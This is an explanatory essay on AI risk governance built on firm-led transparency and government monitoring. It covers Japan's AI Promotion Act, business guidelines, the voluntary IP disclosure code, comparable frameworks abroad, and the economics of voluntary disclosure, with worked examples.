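# Firm-Led Transparency and Government Monitoring in AI Risk Governance

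## The approach and its origin in Japan's AI law

Firm-led transparency combined with government monitoring is an approach to governing artificial intelligence. It has four parts. The government issues guidance for widely used AI, meaning models and services that many members of the public use daily. Firms lead in disclosing how their systems work and what risks those systems carry, and they largely decide what to disclose. The government monitors how firms develop AI and how people use it. It intervenes when a serious problem occurs or is likely to. Japan set out this design in an expert report of 2024–25 and put a version of it into law in 2025. California, the European Union and others combine the same parts in different proportions.

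Japanese AI policy distinguishes between developers, providers and users. For example, one company might train a language model, and a second might train it further on school textbooks and sell it as a tutoring chatbot. A chain of private cram schools might then buy the service for its pupils. The first company is the developer, the second is the provider, and the cram school chain is the user. A user in this sense is generally a business, so the pupils do not count as users.

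Before the launch, all three companies can consult government guidelines, which might advise the developer to reduce inappropriate outputs and share an outline of the model and its risks. Companies face no fines for ignoring them. The developer then discloses to the provider that the model sometimes invents facts. The provider's extra training changes what the model can do, so the developer's risk assessment may no longer hold. The provider must therefore test the model again and tell the schools what it found. Meanwhile, officials survey the firms and collect information on the service because thousands of families now rely on it. If the chatbot then leaks pupils' home addresses, the government asks the companies what happened, works out the cause, advises them on how to prevent a repeat and warns the public. The privacy regulator can also act under a general data-protection law that covers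 AI.

### The problem it addresses

The developer in this story knows what data went into the model, which tests it ran and which ones the model failed. The schools and the government know almost none of this. The four-part design comes from *中間とりまとめ* (2025) ("Interim Report"), by Japan's AI Strategic Council, a panel of outside experts, and its AI Institutional Study Group. They based their case for transparency on this gap in knowledge. They argued that users cannot always find out how a developer dealt with a risk, so a provider may sell a system on a mistaken belief about it, or a user may misapply it. The Study Group also concluded that the government could not learn what firms were doing without the firms' cooperation.

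The other difficulty is that AI develops faster than rules can be made. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained its planned AI bill, article by article, to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. In that briefing, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), officials observed that basic research, model development and commercial use of AI now run in parallel, whereas older technologies went through these stages in sequence. Firms therefore use AI while much about it remains uncertain, and international norms and standards lag behind. Statutes also lag because a rule that restricts people's rights must have a clear scope, which the Study Group pointed out takes time to settle.

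Governments have other ways to deal with both difficulties. Under a licensing system, an authority would have to approve the homework chatbot before it went on sale. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is closer to this than Japan's approach because it bans some systems and requires firms to assess high-risk ones before they reach the market. A check before release makes developers disclose early what they know about a product. It also delays every product, including harmless ones, and requires someone to decide what counts as passing.

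Regulators can also set detailed technical rules. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Firms can tell exactly whether such a threshold applies to them. But the Study Group doubted that these thresholds would keep tracking capability, because developers were producing highly capable models that did not depend on scale. The president revoked the US order in January 2025, two weeks before the Study Group finished its report.

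Japan's design avoids approval delays and thresholds that go out of date, but it gives up checking products before release. Unlike a licensing authority, which can refuse a product it does not understand, a monitoring authority will often learn of a fault from the firm that made the product or from the people it hurt.

### The Study Group's reasoning

The idea of regulating the most capable models by statute was already circulating in Tokyo in early 2024. That February, Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, a group of lawyers and scholars working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, described in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) ("Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI") how Europe, the United States and China were moving towards legal rules for such models, and asked whether Japan needed them too. Three of them later sat on the Council or the Study Group. The report of February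 2025 nevertheless proposed no special regime for the most capable models.

The Study Group first met in August 2024 under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. It heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, the telecoms group NTT and the city of Kobe. It published a draft in December 2024, took public comments for four weeks and adopted the final text on 4 February 2025.

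The Study Group began with public opinion, citing a KPMG survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under current rules and laws, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In Japan, 77% thought AI needed regulation, which was in the middle of the range. The Study Group also noted that about 9% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

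In its briefing to the Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet Office cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety than hope. The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan had to relieve public anxiety to increase AI use. That may be right, though the poll is also consistent with people becoming less anxious after they try AI. Either way, the Cabinet Office's reasoning helps explain why the designers of Japan's approach wanted transparency partly as protection and partly as a way to get more people to use AI.

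The approach starts with existing law. Japanese authorities had already applied ordinary statutes to offences people committed with AI. They treated pornographic deepfakes of celebrities as defamation and copyright infringement, AI-written malware as an offence under the Penal Code's provisions on computer viruses, and the use of an AI-generated woman to talk victims out of their money as fraud. The Study Group drew up a table that matched each type of AI risk to the laws that covered it. In the final version, the only risk without a matching law is that humans might lose control of an artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person across most tasks.

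Some of the laws in the table match their risks only loosely. The draft also listed no law for harmful relationships between people and AI, for which it gave the example of someone who becomes absorbed in conversations with a chatbot and takes their own life. The Study Group added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention after a member of the public suggested it. A basic act in Japan sets national policy on a subject, which is quite different from setting a rule that a chatbot's developer could break.

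Where existing law does not apply, the government can choose between hard law (statutory duties that the state can enforce) and soft law (guidelines, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty). The Study Group considered hard law effective because public bodies can compel compliance, but thought it was rigid and might stunt the field's growth. Soft law can adapt as the technology changes and does less harm to innovation, but it may leave the government dependent on firms' goodwill. The Study Group also described a middle course, in which a statute carries no penalties but can still influence firms by stating their duties. The group concluded that the government should respect firms' autonomy and limit legal regulation to matters where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to be enough.

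The Study Group gave no test for when voluntary effort is inadequate. JEITA, the electronics industry's trade association, asked the government to give its reasons whenever it made that judgment, and an association of financial firms asked for concrete examples. The final text includes neither a commitment to give reasons nor any concrete examples.

The Study Group's reasoning relied heavily on a premise about how Japanese companies respond to regulation. It wrote that they have a reputation for taking legal compliance seriously, and so might hold back research and services more than a new regulation required. In a fast-moving field, the country could then lose its competitiveness. The Study Group offered no data for this claim. JEITA objected to it in the public consultation, whose results appear in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) ("Results of the Call for Comments on the Draft Interim Report").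 It noted that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI that people in Japan use, so the habits of Japanese companies should not be the premise. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, worried that foreign firms might instead weigh the penalties against the profits and operate in legal grey areas.

Even if the premise is true, it supports less than the Study Group wanted. Companies that over-comply with every statute would presumably respond to a mild one too, so the premise supports a light law, which fits the middle course. But it gives no reason to expect the same response from a developer in California. In the homework example, the cram schools and perhaps the provider are Japanese, but the firm that knows most about the model probably is not. The Study Group did accept that any new system should cover foreign firms on equal terms.

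The consultation drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from 1,868 individuals. Many individuals wanted penalties and mandatory disclosure of training data, and some complained that the Study Group had not heard from the holders of rights in that data. Companies mostly worried about the burden of investigations and certification. In response to the calls for penalties, the secretariat added the criminal cases described above, to show how existing law applies, and a list of things for future guidelines to consider: measures against inappropriate outputs, disclosure by developers of an outline of their AI and its risks, and support for transparency about training data. The official English translation, *Interim Report (Tentative)*, is based on the December draft and contains neither addition, but the core reasoning is the same in both versions.

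The Study Group asked for legislation for some purposes: to strengthen the government's central leadership on AI, with clear authority to request cooperation from other agencies, and to put the government's guidelines on a legal footing. It also called for a legal basis for the government to ask domestic and foreign firms to cooperate, because monitoring and the investigation of serious incidents depend on information that firms hold. Existing ministries would continue to regulate medical devices, self-driving cars and critical infrastructure.

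### The AI Promotion Act

On 28 May 2025, the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law to promote the development and use of AI, known in English as the AI Promotion Act. It took full effect on 1 September. Japanese Law Translation, a government service, publishes the law in Japanese and English as *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025). Much of it concerns promotion through computing facilities, training, a national AI plan, and a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister. One Asia Lawyers, a law firm group, observed in *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI Legal System") that only Article 7 of the law's 28 articles in substance addresses companies.

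Article 7 covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in business. It therefore applies to providers and users, as the Study Group defines them, and to developers who bring their models to market. These businesses "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments carry out. This duty is deliberately stronger than the one in Articles 6 and 8, which require research institutes and citizens only to endeavour to cooperate. The Cabinet Office justified the difference on the grounds that businesses link research and society.

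The Act does not specify what cooperation involves, list any documents that a firm must hand over or set a deadline for an answer. Under Article 25, the ministerial headquarters may request materials and explanations from public bodies, but it may only ask others for help, and only where it finds a particular need. Officials had expert hearings in mind when they drafted that power. In *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) ("Reading the New AI Law"), Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the Study Group, regarded the bill's duties of cooperation as largely statements of principle because breaching them has no consequences.

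Transparency itself appears in Article 3, as a principle behind government measures. No article obliges a firm to publish anything.

Under Article 13, the national government is to draw up guidelines in line with the intent of international norms. At the time, these were chiefly the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The Cabinet Office reasoned that non-binding guidelines were enough to honour these norms because they do not call for states to compel anyone. Fukuoka saw the article as providing a legal basis for guidelines that ministries had previously issued without one. The government adopted its guidelines under Article 13 in December 2025.

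Article 16 covers both monitoring and intervention. It tasks the national government with collecting information on AI development and use in Japan and abroad, analysing cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use or development of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and carrying out other useful studies. Based on the results, the government is to give firms and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office expected the information collection to involve questionnaires to firms and public bodies. It mentioned public warnings and a review of existing rules as examples of what might follow an investigation.

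The Study Group wanted the government to look into serious problems that had occurred or were likely to occur, but Article 16, as enacted, provides for case analysis only where an infringement has already taken place. If officials suspected that the homework chatbot was about to leak addresses, they would have to rely on the general power to conduct other studies. Article 16 also gives officials no power to enter premises, compel answers, order changes or take a product off the market, so they must find any such power in another statute.

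### Whether the government can name firms

The Act does not empower the government to publish the names of firms that misbehave, although many accounts of it mention this sanction. The claim goes back to January 2025, when government officials told Jiji Press, a news agency, that the coming bill would let the state investigate malicious cases, advise the firms concerned and then disclose their names. The agency's report, *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025) ("Names of Malicious Firms to Be Published; AI Bill to Omit Penalties"), also said that the bill would contain neither penalties nor orders to improve.

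Lawyers who read the bill looked for the power to name firms in the open-ended wording of Article 16. In *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance called "necessary measures" a broad term and cited press reports as its source for the naming power. Fukuoka thought it conceivable that the government would name a malicious firm under the article to protect the public. Later summaries were less cautious. The legal publisher Chambers, in *AI Regulation in Japan*, says the government may name a business that violates its obligations. Officials' descriptions are vaguer. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* lists "guidance, advice and announcement", and its article-by-article briefing does not mention names.

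Officials therefore intend to name firms publicly, and the Act can plausibly be read to allow it. That uncertainty matters to a firm threatened with naming, because the Act sets no standard of proof for publication and gives the firm no hearing beforehand.

### No penalties, and a review without a date

Japan deliberately left penalties out of the Act, and Fukuoka made the best case for doing so. Fukuoka argued that people use AI in too many ways for a single statute to balance all the interests involved. The law on medicines and medical devices can set suitable rules and penalties for health AI, and the road vehicles law can do so for cars. On this view, the Act does not need penalties of its own. Fukuoka also conceded that some of the sectoral laws had been slow to adapt to AI. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose chatbot, which may belong to no sector. Data-protection law would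 cover the leaked addresses, but it is harder to say which ministry would act if the chatbot gave pupils dangerous advice.

The drafters left a way to revisit the choice in Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, which directs the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take any measures the review shows to be necessary. When the Cabinet Office explained the planned clause in January 2025, it cited risks that were not yet visible but might emerge after the law took effect, and it named new legislation as a possible response. The clause sets no date for the review, whereas Japan's data-protection law is reviewed every three years. According to One Asia Lawyers, the government's second AI Basic Plan, of July 2026, committed it to continuous review of the country's AI rules, including the Act.

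## How non-binding government guidance works

Japan does not fine firms that ignore its AI guidelines, but the guidelines may still change what firms do. A firm that wants to behave well can use them to learn what others expect. A judge may consult them when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care, customers can write them into contracts, and officials who question a firm can compare its answers with them. Surveys suggest that many firms know and use the guidelines, but there is less evidence for the other effects.

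### What Japan's guidelines ask of firms

The main text is the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministries merged three older sets of guidelines into the first version in April 2024 and have revised it about once a year since. Version 1.2 dates from 31 March 2026. The ministries chose soft law for much the same reasons that the Study Group later gave, including a fear that detailed rules would inhibit innovation. The guidelines therefore set goals and mostly let firms decide how to reach them, with examples in an appendix. The closest thing to a sanction is a warning that a firm may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate.

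The company that sells the tutoring chatbot to cram schools is a provider that retrains another firm's model, so the ministries expect it to look after safety in training as a developer would. It should tell the schools that the product uses AI, which model it is built on, how it was trained and tested, and what it does badly. It should also keep logs that would help trace the cause of an accident, appoint an accountable person, and agree with the developer and the schools on who is responsible for what.

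The developer needs to know what the schools want explained, so the provider should pass on their questions. The schools should use the chatbot as the provider intended, tell the provider when circumstances change, and try to protect pupils from unexpected harm.

Firms should provide most of this information only "to the reasonable extent necessary and technically possible", and they need not normally disclose algorithms or source code. The tutoring company decides for itself what is reasonable.

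Version 1.2 is the first to define AI agents, which it describes as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a specific goal. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) ("Updated AI Guidelines for Business Due Next March"), the ministries also added the risks that agents will act in ways nobody intended and give attackers more targets. They advised firms to keep a human involved in decisions and to give agents as few permissions as possible. But if the tutoring company lets its chatbot book lessons and email parents, version 1.2 offers little guidance on which of the three companies should do what.

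The officials in charge of the revision admitted to an expert meeting on 30 October 2026 that the advice on agents was basic and poorly organised. They proposed a table that splits each task by role. To limit permissions, for example, the developer would restrict the data that the model can consult, the provider would restrict the tools it can use, and the school would check regularly that the agent had not exceeded its authority. The developer would also build in a circuit breaker that halts the agent when it misbehaves, and the school would have a procedure for stopping it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun doubted that small firms and local governments could manage the long list of tasks for users, which seemed to suit a large company's IT department. The ministries plan to publish the new version in late March 2027, a year after the text it revises, although speed is supposed to be one advantage of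 soft law.

In December 2025, the government adopted guidelines under the AI Promotion Act on the "appropriateness" of AI development and use. Under these guidelines, as Chambers summarises them, businesses should govern AI as a whole, be transparent enough to earn trust, ensure adequate safety, secure business continuity, and consider the people affected by AI's dependence on data. Like the ministries' guidelines, they are not binding. The tutoring company would learn little new from them, except perhaps that it should plan for how the schools will cope if the chatbot goes down.

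### Evidence that the guidelines matter

In October and November 2025, the communications ministry surveyed member firms of five industry associations about the ministries' guidelines. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 81% knew of the guidelines, up from 79% a year earlier, and 46% used them, up from 40%. The associations included the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably follow AI policy more closely than most companies do, so the figures for Japanese business as a whole are probably lower. In October 2026, the ministries began surveying a much wider group, including local governments.

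A firm can also use the guidelines without behaving differently because of them. For a draft handbook published in March 2026, firms told the two ministries that they consulted the guidelines when writing internal policies, drawing up checklists and preparing staff study sessions. LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo Japan, consults them when it turns broad principles into internal rules. But LY had set up its AI ethics department in October 2023, six months before the guidelines' first version appeared. The guidelines probably shape how a company like this carries out a decision it had already made.

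It is less clear how courts will treat non-binding guidance. Under Japan's Civil Code, a person who negligently infringes someone's rights must pay for the damage, and judges can use a non-binding text to decide how much care was due, as they have in medicine. In January 1996 the Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who had measured a patient's blood pressure every five minutes during spinal anaesthesia, as was common at the time, although the drug's package insert called for a reading every two minutes. The court held that when a doctor departs from such instructions and an accident results, judges should presume negligence unless the doctor had a good reason.

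But a package insert contains a number, while the AI guidelines mostly call for reasonable measures, which is little help to a judge trying to decide what was reasonable. The guidelines' more specific items might matter more. If the tutoring company had kept no logs and put nobody in charge, a pupil's lawyer could point to both failures.

There are firmer signs that the guidelines affect contracts and purchasing. Firms told the ministries that they used the guidelines in contract work for AI products. The government also drew on them in its May 2025 rules for buying and using generative AI, and the Digital Agency has said it may copy the revised advice on agents into those rules. This gives suppliers that want government work a commercial reason to follow advice they could otherwise ignore. In 2026, ASPIC, a trade association for cloud services, began certifying generative AI services whose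 makers disclose details such as which model they use and whether they train on customers' inputs. A third party confirms the disclosures. This evidence doesn't show how many contracts refer to the guidelines or whether any supplier has lost a sale by ignoring them.

Officials could also use the guidelines to judge a company's conduct. After a leak of pupils' addresses, they might ask the tutoring company for its logs and the name of the person responsible, and a company that had neither would struggle to claim that it had followed government advice. This depends on officials comparing firms' practices with the guidance, which the government has declined to do for its newest guidance.

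### The intellectual property code

Artists and publishers want to know whether AI developers trained models on their work. On 25 August 2026, the government adopted a voluntary code under which firms may disclose this, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*. For each of the code's three principles, a firm that accepts the code must either follow the principle or publish its reasons for not doing so. The Cabinet Office borrowed this "comply or explain" method from stewardship codes, which set out how institutional investors should look after their clients' money.

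Under Principle 1, a firm publishes an outline of its model, training data and crawlers (programs that collect pages from the web). It also describes how it protects intellectual property, for example by obeying websites' machine-readable instructions and avoiding pirate sites. Principle 2 lets rights holders who have started or are preparing legal proceedings ask the firm whether its training data include a particular web address. Principle 3 lets a person who has generated content, such as a picture, ask the same question about a site with similar content, if they share the prompt and promise not to use the answer in litigation.

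To answer these questions, the firm checks only the addresses in the request, and only against information it can easily consult. An illustrator can ask about her own website but not whether the training data contain her drawings, so she will not learn of copies on sites she does not know about.

The code applies to firms that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, wherever they are based. It excludes pure research and in-house systems that a firm builds with its own data. The tutoring company would probably fall under it, but only for its own changes to the model. The Cabinet Office assumes that the original developer will account for the rest. If that developer declines to answer questions about its data, the tutoring company can do little more than name the developer.

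Firms do not have to reveal trade secrets or sensitive information about safety and security, though the Cabinet Office expects them to consider a request sincerely before refusing on grounds of secrecy. A firm that says it has no procedure for answering requests must also explain when it expects to have one. Citing a clause in its terms of service is not enough. A claim that an answer is technically impossible counts as an explanation if the firm gives the necessary grounds. Officials told the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (2026), the expert panel behind the code, that they would find it hard to accept cost alone as a reason.

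An explanation can still contain quite little detail. In a sample the Cabinet Office wrote for firms, a company declines to name the business that licensed a model to it, citing a confidentiality clause and saying that the matter is central to its business.

Five firms filed under the generative AI IP code on 26 October 2026, the first day they could, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* ("Five Firms File on First Day of Generative AI IP Code"). SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, agreed to answer both rights holders and users as far as it judged reasonable given the records it keeps. Google disclosed information under Principle 1 but declined the other two principles. Google argued that a model is not a database and does not store web addresses, that the company currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it trained on a particular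 address, and that answers could expose secrets. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, declined because it has no list of the addresses crawled for its training datasets.

Google's point about databases does not answer the question, which is about the data used to train the model, not what the model stores. Its lack of a reliable mechanism is harder to classify. The code requires a company that lacks a procedure to give a date for completing one, unless answering is technically impossible. Google gave no date, and the Cabinet Office does not review filings, so nobody will settle whether it needed to.

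ABEJA's answer points to a different weakness. A firm that keeps no record of the pages it crawled can decline every request, so the code gives firms a reason to keep poor records. Principle 1 includes keeping training logs for a time, but a firm can also decline to do that if it explains why.

### The case for the code, and the complaint against it

The government wants to protect creators without slowing AI down. Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, hoped that people would use AI more if they felt safe with it, which would encourage development. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that the exemption for secrets is meant to avoid making companies excessively cautious. Officials told the intellectual property panel that some AI firms abroad had agreed to disclose information without a court forcing them to.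 They hoped firms and rights holders in Japan would settle matters the same way, and said the government would have to consider legislation if necessary.

*Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the result a gutted regulation that strongly reflected the wishes of business. The Cabinet Office had received 2,161 public comments on an earlier draft, and some commenters had asked for the code to be binding, or for work on a law to begin if enough firms refused to follow it. The drafters instead added a statement that the code was not legally binding, widened the exemption for secrets to cover safety and security, and narrowed the range of firms the code covered. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed these changes.

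Industry did not get every change it wanted. The Japan Internet Providers Association objected that a model's architecture is itself intellectual property, but the drafters kept architecture on the list of things to disclose. They also dropped a planned exception for open-source software after both businesses and rights holders questioned it.

Atsushi Okada, a member of the panel, doubted how far a firm would voluntarily answer someone with whom it was in, or about to enter, a legal dispute. Principle 2 applies only in those circumstances, when the firm has the most to lose by answering. The officials' examples from abroad show that voluntary disclosure can happen, but not that it would be common.

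Comply or explain also needs someone who can act on a bad explanation. A pension fund that dislikes an asset manager's reasons can move its money, but a manga artist cannot remove her drawings from a trained model. The Cabinet Office expects the market to reward firms with good practices. But it also urges everyone not to criticise a firm immediately just for withholding some items, which weakens the public pressure the method relies on.

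Business customers may be the more effective audience. Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the firm Miyake, warned large companies in August 2026 that they could not ignore the code because the public list of firms would let trading partners see how each had responded. Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's chief executive and a member of the panel, asked the government to ensure that the code did not become an excessive burden in public tenders or stock exchange listing reviews. His request suggests he thought the code could hurt companies even without penalties.

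### The Hiroshima code and Singapore's framework

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In the tutoring example, it might therefore apply to the model's developer, but it would not apply to the tutoring company or the schools. Developers should look for and reduce risks before and after release, including the risk that a model could help people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or copy itself. They should report publicly on each significant new system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Other actions include sharing information about incidents, publishing risk-management policies, securing models against theft, helping people to identify AI-generated content, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

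The Hiroshima code is more specific about severe risks and about who should receive information than the Japanese ministries' guidelines are. The guidelines call for a firm to inform its "stakeholders" according to their knowledge and needs, which might mean giving a customer a private document, whereas much of the information under the code goes to the public. Compliance is still voluntary, though developers can report what they have done through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

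Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published in May 2024, is voluntary too. It compares disclosure to a food label. Developers would describe their data, test results, safeguards, known risks and intended uses in a standard format so that buyers could compare models. The framework also suggests dividing responsibility according to how much control each company has, as cloud providers already do with their customers. That would give the tutoring company a starting point for negotiations with a much larger developer.

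Like Japan's AI Safety Institute, Singapore also offers firms software for testing their systems. The larger difference between the two countries is Singapore's standard label. Some commenters on Japan's intellectual property code wanted something similar, with comparable, machine-readable entries. The Cabinet Office publishes examples and links to firms' own pages, so readers have to make the comparison themselves.

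### Where guidance fails

Vague wording is a problem even for firms that want to comply. In January 2026, the business group Japan Association of New Economy complained that the draft intellectual property code gave no clear standard for an explanation, and asked for collections of good examples. By August the government's samples contained only one explanation, as a panel member pointed out. Officials promised to work on a list of questions and answers. In the meantime, careful firms cannot tell when they have done enough, and the lack of a clear standard lets careless firms claim that they have.

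Guidance also has trouble reaching the firms that matter most. Japan's intellectual property code formally covers foreign companies, but *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) found Japanese users doubtful that large overseas developers would comply without the threat of punishment. Google was the only large foreign developer to file on the first day, though others may file later, and it refused the two principles that would have required answers to individual requests. Guidance may also fail to reach small organizations. A small cram school may never have heard of the guidelines, and a survey of technology associations would not find it.

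Even when a firm files, the Cabinet Office checks only that the firm is in business and that its web page exists, then adds the firm to the public list. It does not compare the page with the code, and it will not answer questions from third parties. A firm could therefore publish a false account of its training data and still appear on the list. An artist who suspected this could sue and ask a court to order the firm to produce documents, but the drafters hoped the code would make such lawsuits unnecessary.

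## Why firms disclose risks and when they stay silent

Under Japan's intellectual property code, SB Intuitions agreed to answer questions about its training data, while Google declined. Economists have worked out when a firm will reveal unflattering facts even though the law doesn't require it. Their basic result is optimistic, but it depends on assumptions that often do not hold for AI.

### How silence gives a firm away

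If schools cannot tell a safe tutoring chatbot from an unsafe one, they will pay the same for both, and the maker of the safe one earns nothing for its extra care. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the problem disappears if sellers can prove their claims at no cost.

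Grossman imagined a sealed box that might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague about it, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. Suppose the seller says the box holds at least six. A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits what they hear, so the seller may as well tell the whole truth. The argument works even for a monopolist that will never deal with the same customers again.

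In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she treats the missing item as bad news, so he does best to disclose everything.

Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, a law requiring it is unnecessary and may even do harm. Customers who had bad luck with a product could sue the seller for hiding a relevant fact. To protect themselves, sellers would disclose so much that buyers would struggle to find the facts that mattered. But Grossman also noted that the basic result fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

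### A worked example

Suppose many firms sell tutoring chatbots whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own product's score. Schools do not, but they will pay $1 for each point they expect a product to have. A firm can publish proof of its score or stay silent.

Suppose first that proof is free and every firm starts out silent. Schools expect the average quality, 50, and pay 50. Any firm above 50 can earn more by disclosing, so it does. The silent firms now range from 0 to 50, and schools pay only 25 for their products. Firms between 25 and 50 then disclose too, which lowers the price of a silent firm's product to 12.5. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

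If disclosure costs 10, unravelling stops partway. Let t be the quality of a firm that earns the same whether or not it discloses. If it discloses, it earns t − 10. If it stays silent, schools assume its quality is between 0 and t and pay the average, t/2. Setting t − 10 equal to t/2 gives t = 20, so firms below 20 stay silent. If disclosure costs 30, the same calculation gives t = 60, and most firms stay silent. The cut-off is twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 or more, no firm gains by disclosing.

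Buyers also have to notice silence. Suppose that half of the schools believe disclosures but ignore silence, treating any product without a disclosure as having a quality of 50. Each firm sells equally to both kinds of school and charges each what it is willing to pay. A silent firm at the cut-off earns t/2 from the attentive schools and 50 from the others, which averages t/4 + 25. With a disclosure cost of 10, the cut-off is where t − 10 = t/4 + 25, so t is about 47. The inattentive schools have more than doubled the number of silent firms. Even if disclosure were free, firms with a quality below about 33 would stay silent.

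### Why AI firms have more reasons for silence

Grossman's argument works only if buyers can check sellers' claims. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a patient cannot check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our chatbot is safe for children" is closer to the doctor's claim. If schools could not check such statements, every firm would claim a quality of 100, and schools would ignore them all and pay 50. A claim that the chatbot refused 98% of dangerous requests in a particular test is easier to check, but outsiders need the same test and the same version of the model to confirm it.

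Schools must also know that the firm has something to reveal. A developer that publishes nothing about how its model responds to a suicidal teenager may have had bad results, or may never have run the test. Suppose disclosure is free, and there are 100 firms that never tested their products, with an average quality of 50, and 100 that did, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. If tested firms below a cut-off t stay silent, there are t of them, with an average quality of t/2, so schools expect a silent firm's quality to be (100 × 50 + t × t/2) ÷ (100 + t). A firm at the cut-off earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent, so this must equal t, which makes t about 41. Tested firms with quality below that can stay silent, and schools can't distinguish them from firms that never tested. ABEJA's lack of crawl records leaves outsiders in much the same position as these schools.

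A firm can also choose which facts to report. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he mentioned. An AI developer with results from dozens of tests can easily report only the best ones. A common list of tests would make this harder.

In the worked example, schools pay for every point of safety, but actual schools do not suffer all the harm. If the chatbot leaks a pupil's address, the family suffers more than the school that bought the service. If the underlying model helps someone write malware, the victims may have no connection with the buyer. Suppose schools pay only half a unit for each point of quality because other people bear the rest of the harm. With a disclosure cost of 10, the cut-off is where t/2 − 10 = t/4, so it rises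 from 20 to 40. Buyers would pay nothing to avoid a harm that fell entirely on strangers, so the market would give firms no reason to disclose it. Many of the gravest risks of AI are of this kind, which seriously limits firm-led transparency.

Trade secrets discourage disclosure, perhaps especially by the best firms. A developer with an unusually good safety technique may reveal it by explaining why its model is safe. Buyers who understand this can't take silence as a reliable sign of low quality. But a careless firm can also cite secrecy, and outsiders will struggle to tell it apart from a firm with a real secret to protect.

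Legal exposure works differently because it is greatest for the firms with the most to admit. If the tutoring company writes down that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a pupil's lawyer can use the document to show that the company knew. The company might respond by saying nothing or by not testing for the problem. It might also do what Grossman feared and publish a long list of generic risks, which would offer some protection in court but give schools little help in comparing its product with a rival's.

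Some disclosures also make the product less safe. If a developer explains exactly how its testers got round the model's safeguards, attackers can copy them, so even a government that cared only about safety would not want the developer to publish everything. The developer could give the details privately to officials or to other developers, but schools would then learn little from its public silence.

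Grossman suggested a way around some of these problems. When quality is hard to describe but failure is easy to see, as with a car that breaks down, a seller can offer a full warranty. A seller that offers less reveals that it expects trouble. A model developer could likewise promise to compensate schools for every leak. However, Grossman's proof assumes that customers do not affect the chance of failure, whereas the tutoring company retrains the model and the schools decide how pupils use it. A warranty to the schools would also not cover strangers.

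Grossman saw a possible use for disclosure laws when buyers don't know what to ask. A cram school buying its first chatbot is probably in that position.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Some of the best-known evidence on disclosure comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card to display in its window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their score. Some cities in the county made display compulsory at once, while others let restaurants choose for several months or longer. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these timing differences to study 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, combining inspection scores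 with tax records of revenue.

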